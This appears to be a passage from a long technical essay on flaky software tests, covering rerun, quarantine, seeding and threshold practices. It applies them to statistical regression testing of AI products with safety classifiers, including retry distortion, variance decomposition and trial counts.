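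Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, measured delays in 1,960 open-source Java projects over about a year. They found 52,610 builds that developers had rerun, excluding those that ran again only because a maintainer had to approve them. In 35,634 of these (68%), at least one part both failed and succeeded on the same code. These flaky builds came from 1,005 of the projects, just over half.

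The 68% applies only to builds that somebody chose to rerun, usually because the result looked suspicious. Flaky builds made up about 0.7% of the 4.9 million builds, though this figure excludes any flaky failure that nobody reran.

The rerun builds took 339 years in total, counting each from the start of its first run to the end of its last. This total includes nights, weekends and time the developers spent on something else, so it is more than the working time they lost. The median wait was two hours, compared with two minutes for builds without a rerun. The rerun builds used almost 32 years of computing time.

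Developers also lose trust in their tests. In a survey of 121 developers by Eck and colleagues, 73% said that a flaky test is not fully reliable and that people may start to ignore it. Of those who encountered flaky tests at least a few times a year, 79% considered them a moderate to serious problem.

### Finding flaky tests by rerunning them

The simplest way to find a flaky test is to run it repeatedly on the same code. If the test fails with probability p each time, and the runs are independent, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure is

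n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| How often the test fails | Chance that 10 runs include a failure | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 1.5% | 14% | 199 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

Gruber and Lukasczyk estimate from their Python data that it takes 170 reruns on average to be 95% confident that a passing test is not flaky. A check of 10 or 15 runs finds the flakiest tests but misses most tests that fail only once in 100 runs.

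Rerunning takes much less computing time when a test has just failed and the engineer wants to know whether the failure was a flake. At the time of Luo and colleagues' paper, Google reran such a test up to ten times on the same code and labelled it flaky if it passed even once.

A second failure in a row can be strong evidence of a real fault. Before any rerun, Google's 84% puts the chance of a real fault at about 16%. Suppose that a real fault makes the test fail every time, while a flaky test fails again 1.5% of the time. After a second failure, the chance of a real fault is

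0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.015) = 93%

If the flaky test fails half the time, though, a second failure raises the chance only to 28%. Engineers therefore need to know how often a test has flaked before. Developers in Ge and Zhang's data often had to rerun a build more than once. The first rerun did not change the result in 10,406 of the flaky builds, and in extreme cases it took 20 reruns to change.

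Google's engineers could also mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. Micco points out that a 15-minute test would then take 45 minutes to report a real fault. The rule also hides faults that appear only sometimes. If a change makes a feature fail in half of all runs, a marked test would report the fault only one time in eight.

A flaky test may also behave differently on another computer. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, took 137 flaky tests that don't depend on test order from Gruber and Lukasczyk's collection. They planned 100 ordinary runs of each test and another 100 while the tool Shaker kept the processor and memory busy. Only 62, or 45%, both passed and failed under at least one of the two methods, and 61 passed every time.

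Leal and colleagues conclude that more runs would have recovered few of those 61 tests. That is reasonable for tests that fail 1.5% of the time, since only about 5% of them would pass 200 runs in a row. But a test that fails once in 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of passing all 200, so some of the 61 may still be flaky on the new machine. Leal and colleagues also ran each test by itself, which could have removed interference from other tests.

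Shaker, which runs tests under extra load, found 51 flaky tests and ordinary reruns found 49, so the load made no clear difference overall. It did help reveal timing problems. One test sent two web requests through a program that records traffic, then checked that both were in the record. It failed in 51 of 100 runs under load and in none without it. Load could not help reveal flakiness in a test of a randomised search algorithm, because that test failed when the algorithm drew unlucky random numbers.

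Engineers who understand why a test is flaky can make it fail on demand. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, Sumon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that saved two files and checked that they were identical. Each file included the time to the nearest second, so the test failed whenever the second changed between the two saves. When the researchers inserted a two-second delay between them, the test failed every time. The developers had fixed the test by comparing only the first line and the number of lines, and the fixed version passed even with the delay.

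Rafi and colleagues collected 1,115 reproducible flaky tests, each with the software it needs. They could not reproduce another 431 tests that had been reported as flaky. About 73% of the collected tests rely on behaviour that Java does not guarantee, which an existing tool can trigger at will. Only 3% depend on timing, so the collection contains few examples of the most common cause among the Apache fixes.

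### Flaky tests that fail together

The earlier calculation of 78% assumes that tests flake independently, but they often do not. Parry and Hilton (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, studied 810 flaky tests, using data from 10,000 runs of each project's tests. They grouped tests that tended to fail in the same runs into clusters. Three-quarters of the flaky tests belonged to a cluster, and the average cluster had 13.5 tests. The error messages pointed mainly to unreliable networks and outside services.

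Clustering changes how flaky failures look to a developer. Suppose 100 tests each flake on 1.5% of runs, and they fall into ten groups of ten that always fail together. The average is still 1.5 failures per run. At least one test fails in only 14% of runs, compared with 78% if the tests failed independently, but each of those runs has ten or more failures. A developer who sees ten tests fail at once might reasonably suspect a serious fault in the code change, when the cause is a brief network outage.

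An immediate rerun is also less informative in that case. If the network is still down, the flaky tests will fail again, and the 93% from the earlier calculation will be far too high. It is safer to wait before rerunning, or to check whether unrelated changes are failing in the same way.

Clusters also reduce repair work, since one fix can repair many tests. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026), a study of SAP's HANA database, counts 127 reports of fixed problems that each linked several tests to a single issue.

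A flaky test can also affect many projects at once. Xiao and colleagues studied a year of builds from OpenStack, a family of cloud-computing projects that share many of their tests. They found 1,535 tests that were flaky in more than one project, and these tests affected about 55% of the projects. The most frequent, a test of virtual disks, appeared 201 times in the data and was flaky in 16 projects. The developers suspected the cause was a change in Libvirt, an outside program that manages virtual machines.

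The same test ran reliably in another OpenStack project, and 1,105 tests were flaky in some projects but stable in others. In 89% of the cases that Xiao and colleagues examined, the projects' CI processes contained race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Different settings and software versions contributed to 21% of cases. Whether a test is flaky can therefore depend on the system that runs it as well as on the test's own code.

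### Flaky failures that expose real faults

A test can be flaky because the program it tests is faulty. If a banking program occasionally loses a payment when two arrive at the same moment, a correct test of payments will occasionally fail. It can pass and fail on the same code, so it is flaky by definition, but removing it would leave customers with the bug.

Luo and colleagues found that 24% of the Apache fixes changed the program under test, and that 94% of those changes fixed a real bug, so more than a fifth of the flaky tests had exposed a fault in the program. Mozilla developers traced 34% of the interference problems to the program, but almost none of the other kinds. Across all categories, they traced about one in ten problems to the program.

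Both studies looked only at flaky tests that someone had fixed, so neither gives the share of all flaky tests that point to real bugs. Developers may be quicker to fix a flaky test when they suspect a real bug, which would make these figures too high. They may also have switched off or ignored tests that had found real bugs, which would then be missing from the data. When a reader asked Micco how often flaky tests pointed to real problems, the answer was that Google did not keep an accurate count.

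Habchi and colleagues heard about the same problem in interviews with 14 experienced practitioners. Faulty or unpredictable features were sometimes labelled "flaky tests" and so escaped investigation. Mozilla also recorded some permanent failures as intermittent. Its developers reported 24 such cases among the 248 failures they classified.

If a test fails and then passes when rerun, that shows only that its result can vary, not whether the test or the program is at fault. Google used a tool that automatically quarantined tests that flaked too often, so that they no longer held up changes, and filed a bug report for the developers. Micco warned that quarantining a test could easily hide a real bug in the program. Another Google tool looked for changes in how often a test flaked and tried to find the code change responsible. This can catch a fault that makes an already flaky test fail more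 often.

### Assuming that all tests are flaky

Böhme (2018) reports in *Assurance in Software Testing* that Harman and O'Hearn, drawing on their experience at Facebook, made the more radical proposal that researchers should assume all tests are flaky. Under that assumption, a test that passed or failed once could have done the opposite, so engineers have to estimate how often it fails and whether a code change has made it fail more often.

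Böhme thinks statistics can handle only some flaky tests. The usual formulas for repeated trials apply if each run has the same probability of failing and no run affects another. An example is a test whose result depends on how the computer happens to schedule two tasks. Böhme calls this "flakiness due to non-determinism".

The formulas fail when something changes between runs, which Böhme calls flakiness due to statefulness. If someone enters "1+1" twice into a calculator program without clearing it, the second result differs because the program reads "1+11+1". More runs would not reveal a stable failure rate. Böhme recommends restoring the program and its whole environment to exactly the same state before each run, which outside testers of a hosted AI service cannot do.

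Böhme suggests using the turning point test to find out which kind of flakiness a test has. It counts how often a series of results changes direction, and too many or too few turns suggest that the runs are not independent. The standard version assumes that no two neighbouring results are equal, so it would suit a measurement such as running time better than a series of passes and failures.

Google's engineers could not get rid of flaky tests despite years of effort, which supports Harman and O'Hearn's proposal. The difficulty of proving that a test is stable also supports it. A test that has passed 100 times may still fail once in 1,000 runs, so whether a test counts as flaky depends on how many times it has been run.

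The main argument against expecting every test to flake is that developers can find and remove the cause of many flaky tests, as they did with the HBase test. A team that expected every test to flake might stop trying. Micco saw a milder form of this at Google, where the rule about three failures in a row encouraged developers to ignore flakiness in their own tests. He wrote in reply to a reader that a test that fails reliably is "far better than a test that is flaky".

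Harman and O'Hearn addressed their proposal to researchers, which makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Methods for choosing tests or locating faults should still work when some test results are wrong, and developers can keep fixing the tests whose flakiness they understand.

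## Which software testing practices carry over to AI systems

Software engineers usually deal with a flaky test by rerunning it, quarantining it, or finding and removing the cause of the variation. These practices rest on four assumptions:

1. The test has a single correct verdict, pass or fail.
2. The variation comes from the test or its environment, not from the program.
3. Each rerun is independent of the one before.
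4. A false pass costs little.

All four are doubtful for an AI product with a safety layer. Each had already failed somewhere in ordinary software, so AI testers can learn from how engineers handled those failures.

### Where the four assumptions fail

Rasheed and colleagues take the usual view that a test is useful only if it has the same outcome every time it runs on the same code. Their review left out research on algorithms that are random by design, although these are the closest thing in ordinary software to a language model. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) says that correctness for an AI agent is often "distributional rather than point-valued". If a model gives a harmful answer to a request in 10% of runs, a grader can still judge each answer, but the test item has no single correct verdict, so the result to report is the 10% rate.

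An AI product's behavior varies by itself, so testers can't assume that variation in results comes from the test or its environment. The model samples its answers, the safety layer reacts to them, and customers experience the same variation as testers. Some variation still comes from the test, such as from an inconsistent grader or a test machine with too little memory. It therefore helps to check whether customers would also encounter each source of variation.

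In ordinary software, about a quarter of the Apache fixes changed the program under test. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) studied 10,000 builds of the open-source web browser Chromium in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* and found that tests that were flaky at some point had caught more than a third of the regression faults.

Reruns of a hosted AI product may not be independent, because one request can affect the next. A block can send the rest of a conversation to a fallback model, and a series of harmful test prompts can raise an account's risk level. The flaky tests that Parry and Hilton studied in ordinary software often failed together, even though the researchers who collected the data rebooted the machine after every run.

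A false pass in ordinary software often does little harm because developers can fix the bug in the next update. A company can't take back an AI system's harmful answer, and the same fault may affect many people before anyone reports it. Some false passes outside AI also do serious harm. A reader of Google's post on flaky tests recalled a phone factory in the 1990s where a badly adjusted camera let low-quality displays through. The test station had an unusually high pass rate, but nobody noticed the problem until quality auditors examined the data.

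### Flaky tests in machine-learning projects

Developers of machine-learning software have had to test programs that behave randomly for years. Dutta, Shi and colleagues (*Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, 2020) searched 345 open-source projects and found 75 bug reports and code changes that dealt with flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on the same code. Randomness in the algorithms caused 45 of the 75 problems, a far larger share than in Apache projects.

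One test trained a program to play a simple game and required an average score above 20. The program sometimes chose random moves, so its average occasionally fell below 20 even though the code was correct.

The developers used these fixes, sometimes two for the same problem:

| What the developers did | Number of fixes |
|---|---|
| Adjusted the test's threshold | 15 |
| Corrected the test | 13 |
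| Fixed the random seed | 12 |
| Removed or disabled the test | 10 |
| Marked the test as flaky, so that it reruns after a failure | 10 |
| Corrected the program | 9 |
| Changed settings such as the number of training steps | 8 |
| Other | 2 |

Only 22 of the 79 fixes corrected a mistake in the test or the program. Adjusting a threshold can be reasonable, but loosening it makes real faults harder to detect. One test in cleverhans, a library of attacks on machine-learning models, required a model's accuracy under attack to stay below 6%. When the accuracy occasionally went higher, the developers raised the limit to 7%.

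Xia, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *FASER*, measured how much loose thresholds weaken tests by inserting artificial bugs into 22 projects and recording how often 87 tests caught them. They then looked for thresholds that would catch more bugs while correct code still passed more than 99% of the time. They could tighten the thresholds of 23 of the 87 tests, which raised those tests' chance of catching an artificial bug by about 16 percentage points on average.

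Another cleverhans test required that fewer than 50% of a model's labels stay the same under attack. The researchers changed a minus sign to a plus sign in the attack, which weakened it, but the test still passed. They calculated that a limit of 29% would work better.

*FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) presents a tool that also derives thresholds from data. The tool runs a test several times, estimates how extreme the results can get, and sets the threshold for a chosen level of confidence. It proposed fixes for 28 of 35 tests.

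AI testers can set limits on block rates or harm rates in the same way. They can measure how much the rate varies when nothing has changed, then check that a deliberate fault, such as a disabled classifier, pushes the rate past the limit. A team that raised the limit after every failure would eventually accept almost any system.

### Retrying until a test passes

Chromium's test system reruns a failed test up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and lets the build through. This makes sense if the program is deterministic and the failure came from a slow machine, because one pass then shows that the code works. But when a model samples its answers, one harmless answer shows only that it sometimes gives harmless answers.

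If a system gives a harmful answer to a request 10% of the time, a tester who runs the test up to three times and accepts any pass will pass the system 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.1³), assuming the runs are independent. The chance of at least one harmful answer in three runs is 27% (1 − 0.9³).

The table gives the chance of passing under different rules:

| Harmful answers | One run | Any of three runs passes | Any of six runs passes (Chromium's rule) | All three runs pass |
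|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 97% |
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 98.4% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 74% | 0.8% |

Under Chromium's rule, a system that gave harmful answers four times out of five would still pass about three-quarters of the time.

Retries also distort average scores. If every item in a test fails 5% of the time and the harness retries each failure once, the reported failure rate is 0.05², or 0.25%. A team that allowed no retries would report a rate 20 times as high for the same product.

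Repeated attempts generally raise the chance of at least one harmful answer. Many people use a product, and some ask more than once, so a safety test shouldn't discard failures.

Requiring every run to pass has the opposite problem. If a test has 100 items, each with a 1% chance of a harmful answer, the chance that all of them pass three runs is about 5%. A tester who considers 1% acceptable would still reject the system almost every time. Keeping every result and reporting the rate is better. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to decide.

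Retrying a failed test carries over when something unrelated to the content of the answer, such as a failed connection, prevented the product from answering. A time-out may not qualify, because harmful answers could be longer than refusals and so time out more often. A block doesn't qualify, because it is part of the product's behavior. If the product automatically retries before showing the customer anything, the test harness should allow the same retries.

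### Quarantining unstable tests

If 80 items in a safety test never produce a harmful answer and 20 do so 10% of the time, the average harm rate is 2%. A team that quarantined the 20 unstable items would report zero. It would also lose the items most sensitive to a change in a classifier's threshold.

In a study of Chromium, Haben and colleagues trained models to predict from a test's code whether it was flaky. The models' predictions that a test was flaky were correct 99.2% of the time. But developers who ignored every failure the models classified as flaky would have missed about 76% of the regression faults.

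Both figures can be true because real faults are rare. Suppose 990 of 1,000 failures are flaky and ten come from real faults. If a model labels 974 of the flaky failures and eight of the real ones as flaky, 99.2% of its 982 flaky labels are correct, but it has mislabeled eight of the ten real failures.

Better prediction of flaky tests would only partly solve the problem. About 56% of the faults were missed because the models wrongly labelled a stable test as flaky, but another 20% were missed when a test that really was flaky found a real fault. Haben and colleagues therefore recommend predicting whether a particular failure is flaky, though a model trained to do so wrongly dismissed about 20% of the failures caused by real faults. That rate may be too low for AI systems, because the study counted a failure as a real fault only if every rerun also failed. A fault that makes an AI model give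 a harmful answer in one run out of ten would usually count as flakiness.

Teams can still use a milder form of quarantine. An engineer commenting on Google's post described moving inconsistent tests out of the set a change must pass to go in, but continuing to run them, hundreds of times if possible. In this engineer's experience, a test of a complex system that never flakes also tends never to find bugs. For an AI product, the team would need to keep publishing the rate for each quarantined item. The team can justify removing an item when it is faulty, for instance because the question is ambiguous and experts can't agree on the right answer.

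### Fixing random seeds

A fixed seed makes a random program repeat the same run. PySyft, a machine-learning library, had a test that trained a small model for six rounds and checked that its error had fallen. Occasionally the error hadn't fallen, so the developers fixed the seed at 42, reduced the training to two rounds, and required the error to equal 0.18085284531116486. The test became deterministic, but any later change in the order of the random numbers could make it fail.

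In *To Seed or Not to Seed?*, Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic (2022) found 461 tests in 114 machine-learning projects that failed without fixed random seeds. They call fixing a seed a "workaround" because a different sequence of random numbers might reveal a bug. They tried to make 42 of the tests less flaky by other means, such as adjusting the algorithm's settings, and developers had accepted 19 of these changes when the study appeared.

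Developers disagree about fixed random seeds. When Dutta and colleagues removed the seeds from geomstats, a geometry library, one test sometimes failed with one of the library's three numerical back ends. That back end used lower precision, and the test's error limit was too tight for it. The developers accepted a looser limit. The researchers present this as a bug that a seed had hidden, although the fix changed only the test.

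The developers of PsyNeuLink, a modelling tool from Princeton University, rejected a similar change. They wanted the test to fail even when only the sequence of random numbers had changed, so that they could check whether their code had caused each failure. This can work for a team that sees every change to its software and has time to investigate, but a customer of a hosted model has no list of changes to examine.

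Using one fixed seed for a safety test is risky because every run repeats the same random choices. If a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, there is a 90% chance that the chosen seed produces a harmless answer, and every rerun will then pass. Testers who run their own model should choose many seeds before seeing any results and record the outcome for each. Dutta and colleagues' tool, FLASH, similarly runs each test at least 30 times with different seeds, continues until the results stabilize, and reports which seeds caused a failure so that developers can replay it.

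Every random component needs its own recorded seed. Two of the 75 flaky-test problems arose because the tests set seeds inconsistently across several random-number generators. An AI product may have one generator for the main model, one for a reasoning monitor and one for the grader. Even a complete set of seeds has little value after a model update, because the new weights change the probabilities, so the same random numbers can produce different text.

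### The dispute over determinism

Some researchers want to remove variation, while others think testers should accept it. Thinking Machines Lab, which developed batch-invariant computation, treats inconsistent results at temperature 0 as a fault to fix. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal et al., 2026) argues that this is the wrong goal. A language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and the paper argues that reducing these probabilities to one answer hides information that testers need.

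Joshi and colleagues distinguish three goals. Bitwise determinism means every run produces exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means the output can vary, but each kind of answer keeps the same frequency. Semantic stability means the wording can change, but the meaning or outcome stays the same. They accept that bitwise determinism is extremely valuable for debugging and regression testing, but argue that the other two should take priority.

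Their strongest argument concerns rare failures. A single deterministic run can miss an answer that customers receive one time in 100. Greedy decoding can make failures look rarer or more common than they are. The toy customer-support agent from the first section denies 1.9% of requests at temperature 1.0 and none at temperature 0. If a model were 51% likely to start a harmful answer and 49% likely to start a refusal, greedy decoding would start the harmful answer every time.

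The experiments give less support to the argument against determinism itself. Joshi and colleagues report that deterministic tests understate rare failures compared with tests that use many samples and vary the prompts. Because those tests changed both the sampling and the prompts, the difference can't be attributed to determinism alone.

The argument also applies more to greedy decoding than to deterministic computation. A developer can make the computation deterministic and still sample at temperature 1.0. With 1,000 recorded seeds, the developer gets 1,000 different draws, can estimate how often a harmful answer occurs, and can replay any draw exactly.

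Replaying runs helps developers trace a result to its cause. Huo and colleagues note that when an agent fails, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a defect, the sampling, the environment, or a combination. Suppose a developer retrains an exchange classifier, leaves the main model unchanged, and repeats the same 1,000 seeded runs. The model writes the same text up to any block, so if an answer that used to get through is now blocked, the new classifier must be responsible. Without determinism, the developer could still score stored answers with both classifiers, but replaying an agent's whole task would be harder.

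If a commercial service became fully deterministic, testers would still need to measure rates, because people word their requests differently. Repeating the same request would always produce the same answer, so testers would have to sample different wordings instead.

Joshi and colleagues call for measuring variation. Bhardwaj goes further and calls it a "feature" of agents that testing has to accommodate. This is right about testing, because a test that suppresses variation measures a system customers don't use. It is too broad as a description of the product. Sampling helps people who want several drafts of a poem, but nobody benefits when server load changes the answer to a mathematics problem or when a reasoning monitor's decision about the same text flips. Developers should remove such variation where practical, and testers should measure what remains.

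### Replacing outside services with recorded responses

When a program depends on an outside service, engineers often test it with a stand-in that returns recorded responses. The program then gets the same input in every run, and a network failure can't affect the test. Agent developers can do the same for web searches, databases and other tools.

A recorded stand-in for a tool works only if the agent makes a request that is in the recording. An agent samples its actions, so it may search for "refund policy" in one run and "return an item" in the next. If the recording contains only the first search, the tester needs a rule for handling the second, such as returning a simulated response. Treating the second search as a failure would penalise a reasonable choice. Huo and colleagues add that a stand-in must reproduce the effect of the tool's description as well as its results, because the agent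 reads the description when deciding what to do.

Testers can also replace the model with recorded answers, which is a cheap and reliable way to check the surrounding software, for example whether a harness correctly counts blocks and fallbacks. Bhardwaj reports that four of six kinds of agent test can run on recorded traces without new model calls, which accounts for the "100% cost savings" in the paper's abstract.

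However, old recordings can't reveal a change in the service. Bhardwaj's opening example is an imagined agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday. The provider silently updates the model, and by Wednesday the agent routes 71% correctly. A test on Monday's traces would still pass on Wednesday. Only new traces would show the drop, and they are free only if customers' use of the product generates them.

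### Testing components separately

Large tests at Google were far flakier than small ones, which is one reason to test the parts of an AI product separately. This practice carries over especially well to an exchange classifier. If a developer saves a set of requests and answers and freezes the classifier, every rerun should give nearly the same scores. The four assumptions then nearly hold, except the one about the consequences of a false pass, and a changed verdict on an item well away from the threshold is good evidence of a regression.

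Testing the model and the safety classifier separately is not enough to predict how the whole product behaves. Suppose the main model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in a test, and the classifier misses 20% of the harmful answers in a separate collection. Multiplying the two rates suggests that a harmful answer will reach the customer in 2% of requests. This is correct only if the classifier also misses 20% of this model's harmful answers. The true figure could be anywhere from zero, if the classifier catches them all, to 10%, if it misses them all.

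Testers therefore need some end-to-end tests, in which requests pass through the complete product. Huo and colleagues consider these especially important for agents, because success often depends on how models, tools, memory and outside services work together. End-to-end tests are also the hardest to interpret, because every source of variation is present at once. Testers can use them to measure what customers get, and use component tests to find out why it changed. Outside testers usually can't run component tests, because a commercial service doesn't let them send text to its classifier alone.

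### Tracking a flakiness score for each test

Some companies score each test by how inconsistent its results are. According to Haben and colleagues, Apple based its score on how often a test's result changed and on entropy, which measures how evenly passes and failures are mixed. Apple reduced flakiness by 44% with less than a 1% loss in fault detection.

For a test that fails with probability p, the entropy in bits is

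H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 if the result is always the same and 1 if passes and failures are equally likely. It is 0.47 whether a system gives harmful answers 10% or 90% of the time, and a system that always gives a harmful answer gets the best possible score, 0. A safety team can use entropy to find unstable items but must report the harm rate next to it.

Combining entropy with the number of times a result changes can help separate chance from drift. Suppose two items each pass five times and fail five times in ten daily runs, so both have an entropy of 1. One passes for five days and then fails for five, so its result changes once, while the other alternates and changes nine times. The first pattern suggests that the system changed after the fifth day, though ten runs are too few to be sure.

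A test's history is less useful for judging a single failure. In Chromium, 88% of the flaky tests had flaked before, so Haben and colleagues could predict flaky failures very accurately just by checking whether a test had ever flaked. But a test that has often flaked can still find a real fault. For an AI product, it is more useful to check whether an item now fails more often than it used to.

Looking for items that fail in the same runs also helps. Parry and Hilton compared flaky tests using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of runs in which both tests failed, divided by the number in which at least one did. If one test failed in three runs and another failed in those three and two more, the distance is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. In an AI test, small distances between many biology questions would suggest a shared cause, such as a classifier update or a temporary service fault.

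Asking a language model which items look unstable doesn't replace repeated runs. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) tried this with three language models on ordinary software tests and concluded that test code alone doesn't contain enough information to detect some kinds of flakiness. The models' classifications also varied between runs, even with greedy decoding at temperature 0.

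### Checking properties and relations instead of exact text

Engineers who can't predict a program's exact output can check a property that every correct output must have. A test of a sorting program can check that the numbers come out in ascending order. Property checks suit AI systems because many differences in wording don't matter. Server load, for example, changed Qwen3-30B's wording far more often than its final answers.

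For an agent, the property can concern the result of its work. Huo and colleagues point to the benchmarks τ-bench and OSWorld, which check the state an agent leaves a system in rather than only what it writes. A test of a customer-service agent could check that the right customer received the right refund, however the agent worded its message.

A property can also cover the agent's intermediate actions, such as never deleting a file without permission. Many failures are visible only in these actions, but Huo and colleagues find that developers rarely turn the checks they make while debugging into automatic tests.

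Bhardwaj condenses each run into a "fingerprint" of features such as tool use and output structure. In the experiments, comparing fingerprints had an 86% chance of detecting a change in cases where pass/fail verdicts had no chance of detecting one. A changed fingerprint is a reason to investigate but not necessarily a regression, since the agent may have found a better way to do the task.

The property a test checks must be one that correct behaviour guarantees. Developers of zfit, a statistics library, wanted to check that a function returned its results in a fixed order. Their test required this order to differ from that of an unordered collection, but the two occasionally matched by chance and the test failed. The developers rewrote it to check that repeated calls returned the same order. Requiring every refusal to contain an apology would be a similar mistake in an AI test.

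Metamorphic testing checks whether the outputs for two related inputs have the expected relation, so testers don't need to know the correct output for either. A safety layer should usually make the same decision when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. Adding an irrelevant encyclopaedia article to a harmful request should not make the layer accept it. Checks like these could have exposed the sensitivity to rewording and added documents that researchers found in open-weight safety classifiers.

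In a system that behaves randomly, the relation applies to rates. If a safety layer blocks each of two wordings 20% of the time, it treats them equally, but a test that runs each wording once will get different decisions 32% of the time and report a fault that isn't there. The tester has to send each wording many times and compare the block rates.

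## How to design a regression test for a system that behaves randomly

A regression test for a system that behaves randomly has to check whether an update has lowered the pass rate by more than the team tolerates.

Before it runs the test, the team chooses the size of fall it wants to catch (the tolerated change, δ) and the chances it will accept of a false alarm and of a missed regression. A false alarm is a report of a fall when the rate hasn't changed, and a missed regression is a fall of δ that the test doesn't report. Many researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a missed regression (80% power). A safety team may find a 20% chance of missing a regression too high. Compared with 80% power, 90% power takes about a third more trials and 95% takes about two-thirds more.

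The team also has to decide which success rate matters. Bjarnason and colleagues tested a coding model that solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. An update could change the last two rates without changing the average.

### Between-item and within-item variance

An average score depends on chance in two ways. The test contains only some of the questions it could have contained, and the system could have answered each one differently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. For a test with m items and k runs of each,

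variance of the average score = B ÷ m + W ÷ (m × k)

B is the between-item variance, which measures how widely the items' true pass rates differ. W is the within-item variance, the average of p(1 − p) over the items, where p is an item's pass rate. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the B and W terms. More runs per item shrink only the W term, while more items shrink both.

In one of Miller's examples, the items' pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes B 1/12 and W 1/6. The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points:

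| Design | Attempts | Standard error for similar items in general | Standard error for these exact items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one run each | 100 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 items, five runs each | 500 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 items, 20 runs each | 2,000 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 500 items, one run each | 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The last column leaves out B, because the choice of items adds no uncertainty if the team cares only about those items. NIST's guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), makes the same distinction, calling performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on similar questions in general "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

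NIST's *New Report*, an introduction to that guidance, gives an example of when more runs help. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. The models answered each question about simple tables fairly consistently, but some of those questions were much harder than others. The questions about logical fallacies were more alike in difficulty, but the models answered each one less consistently. Extra runs would therefore do more to make the fallacies score precise, and extra questions would do more for the tables score.

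Setting the temperature to 0, where a provider still allows it, is a poor way to reduce the variance. If the items in Miller's example were true-or-false questions with one-word answers, every pass rate would become either 0% or 100%, apart from rounding effects. This would remove W but triple B, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run would have the same variance as before, and repeating the test would no longer reduce it.

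### Comparing the same items before and after

A regression test normally uses the same items for both versions, so a hard item counts equally against each. The variance of the measured change is

D ÷ m + (W_old + W_new) ÷ (m × k)

D measures how much the change in pass rate differs from item to item. If an update lowers every item's pass rate by the same amount, D is zero and the choice of items doesn't matter. A new safety classifier tends to block a few items completely and leave the rest alone, which makes D large. The team can then measure the effect on its own items precisely and still not know the effect on other requests.

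Miller calculates how much repeated runs help when comparing two models on 198 questions, where the models' pass rates on each question have a correlation of 0.5. Going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. Both figures are slightly too high because the paper uses 1/9 for D, the variance across questions of the difference between the models' pass rates, while its own assumptions give 1/12. The figures should be about 12.9 and 6.8.

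With one run per item, the comparison is a count of the items whose verdict flipped. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) uses a variant of McNemar's test (1947) to check whether a faster version of a model has lost accuracy. If nothing has changed, a flipped item is as likely to go from fail to pass as from pass to fail.

For example, a model's score on 500 items falls from 80% to 76%. If the pairing is ignored, the chance of a fall at least this large is about 6%, which most researchers would not call significant. But 30 items went from pass to fail and only ten from fail to pass. The chance of 30 or more heads in 40 coin tosses is 0.11%, so the fall is almost certainly real. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

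The same reasoning gives a quick way to measure a test's noise. If a share f of m items flips between two runs of an unchanged system, the standard error of the change in score is √(f/m). *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, compared a coding model with and without a simulated user who steps in only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts ran under identical conditions. Even at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between the two sets of first attempts. The standard error is therefore about 1.1 points, and a difference of up to about two points between single runs could easily be chance.

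Items that never flip make this comparison more expensive without adding information, and Kübler and colleagues recommend removing those that are unlikely to flip. *AgentLens* (2026) suggests how much a team might save. In five identical runs of a coding agent, 15 of 32 test scenarios always passed, one always failed, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

Removing the stable items is risky when the safety layer may change. Anthropic's July classifier, for example, unexpectedly affected debugging. It is safer to run each stable item once and repeat only the unstable ones.

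### How many trials a test needs

To compare two pass rates, p₁ before and p₂ after, a team needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ δ²

independent trials of each version. For a 5% false-alarm rate that counts both rises and falls, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.

Suppose a model correctly refuses 95% of harmful requests and the team wants to detect a fall to 93%. The squared term is 7.85, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0651 = 0.1126, and δ² is 0.0004, so the test needs about 2,200 trials per version. For regressions, Bhardwaj uses the formula for a one-sided test, which detects only falls. This lowers z₁ to 1.645 and the requirement to about 1,740 trials per version.

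| Fall in correct refusals | Trials per version, two-sided | Trials per version, one-sided |
|---|---|---|
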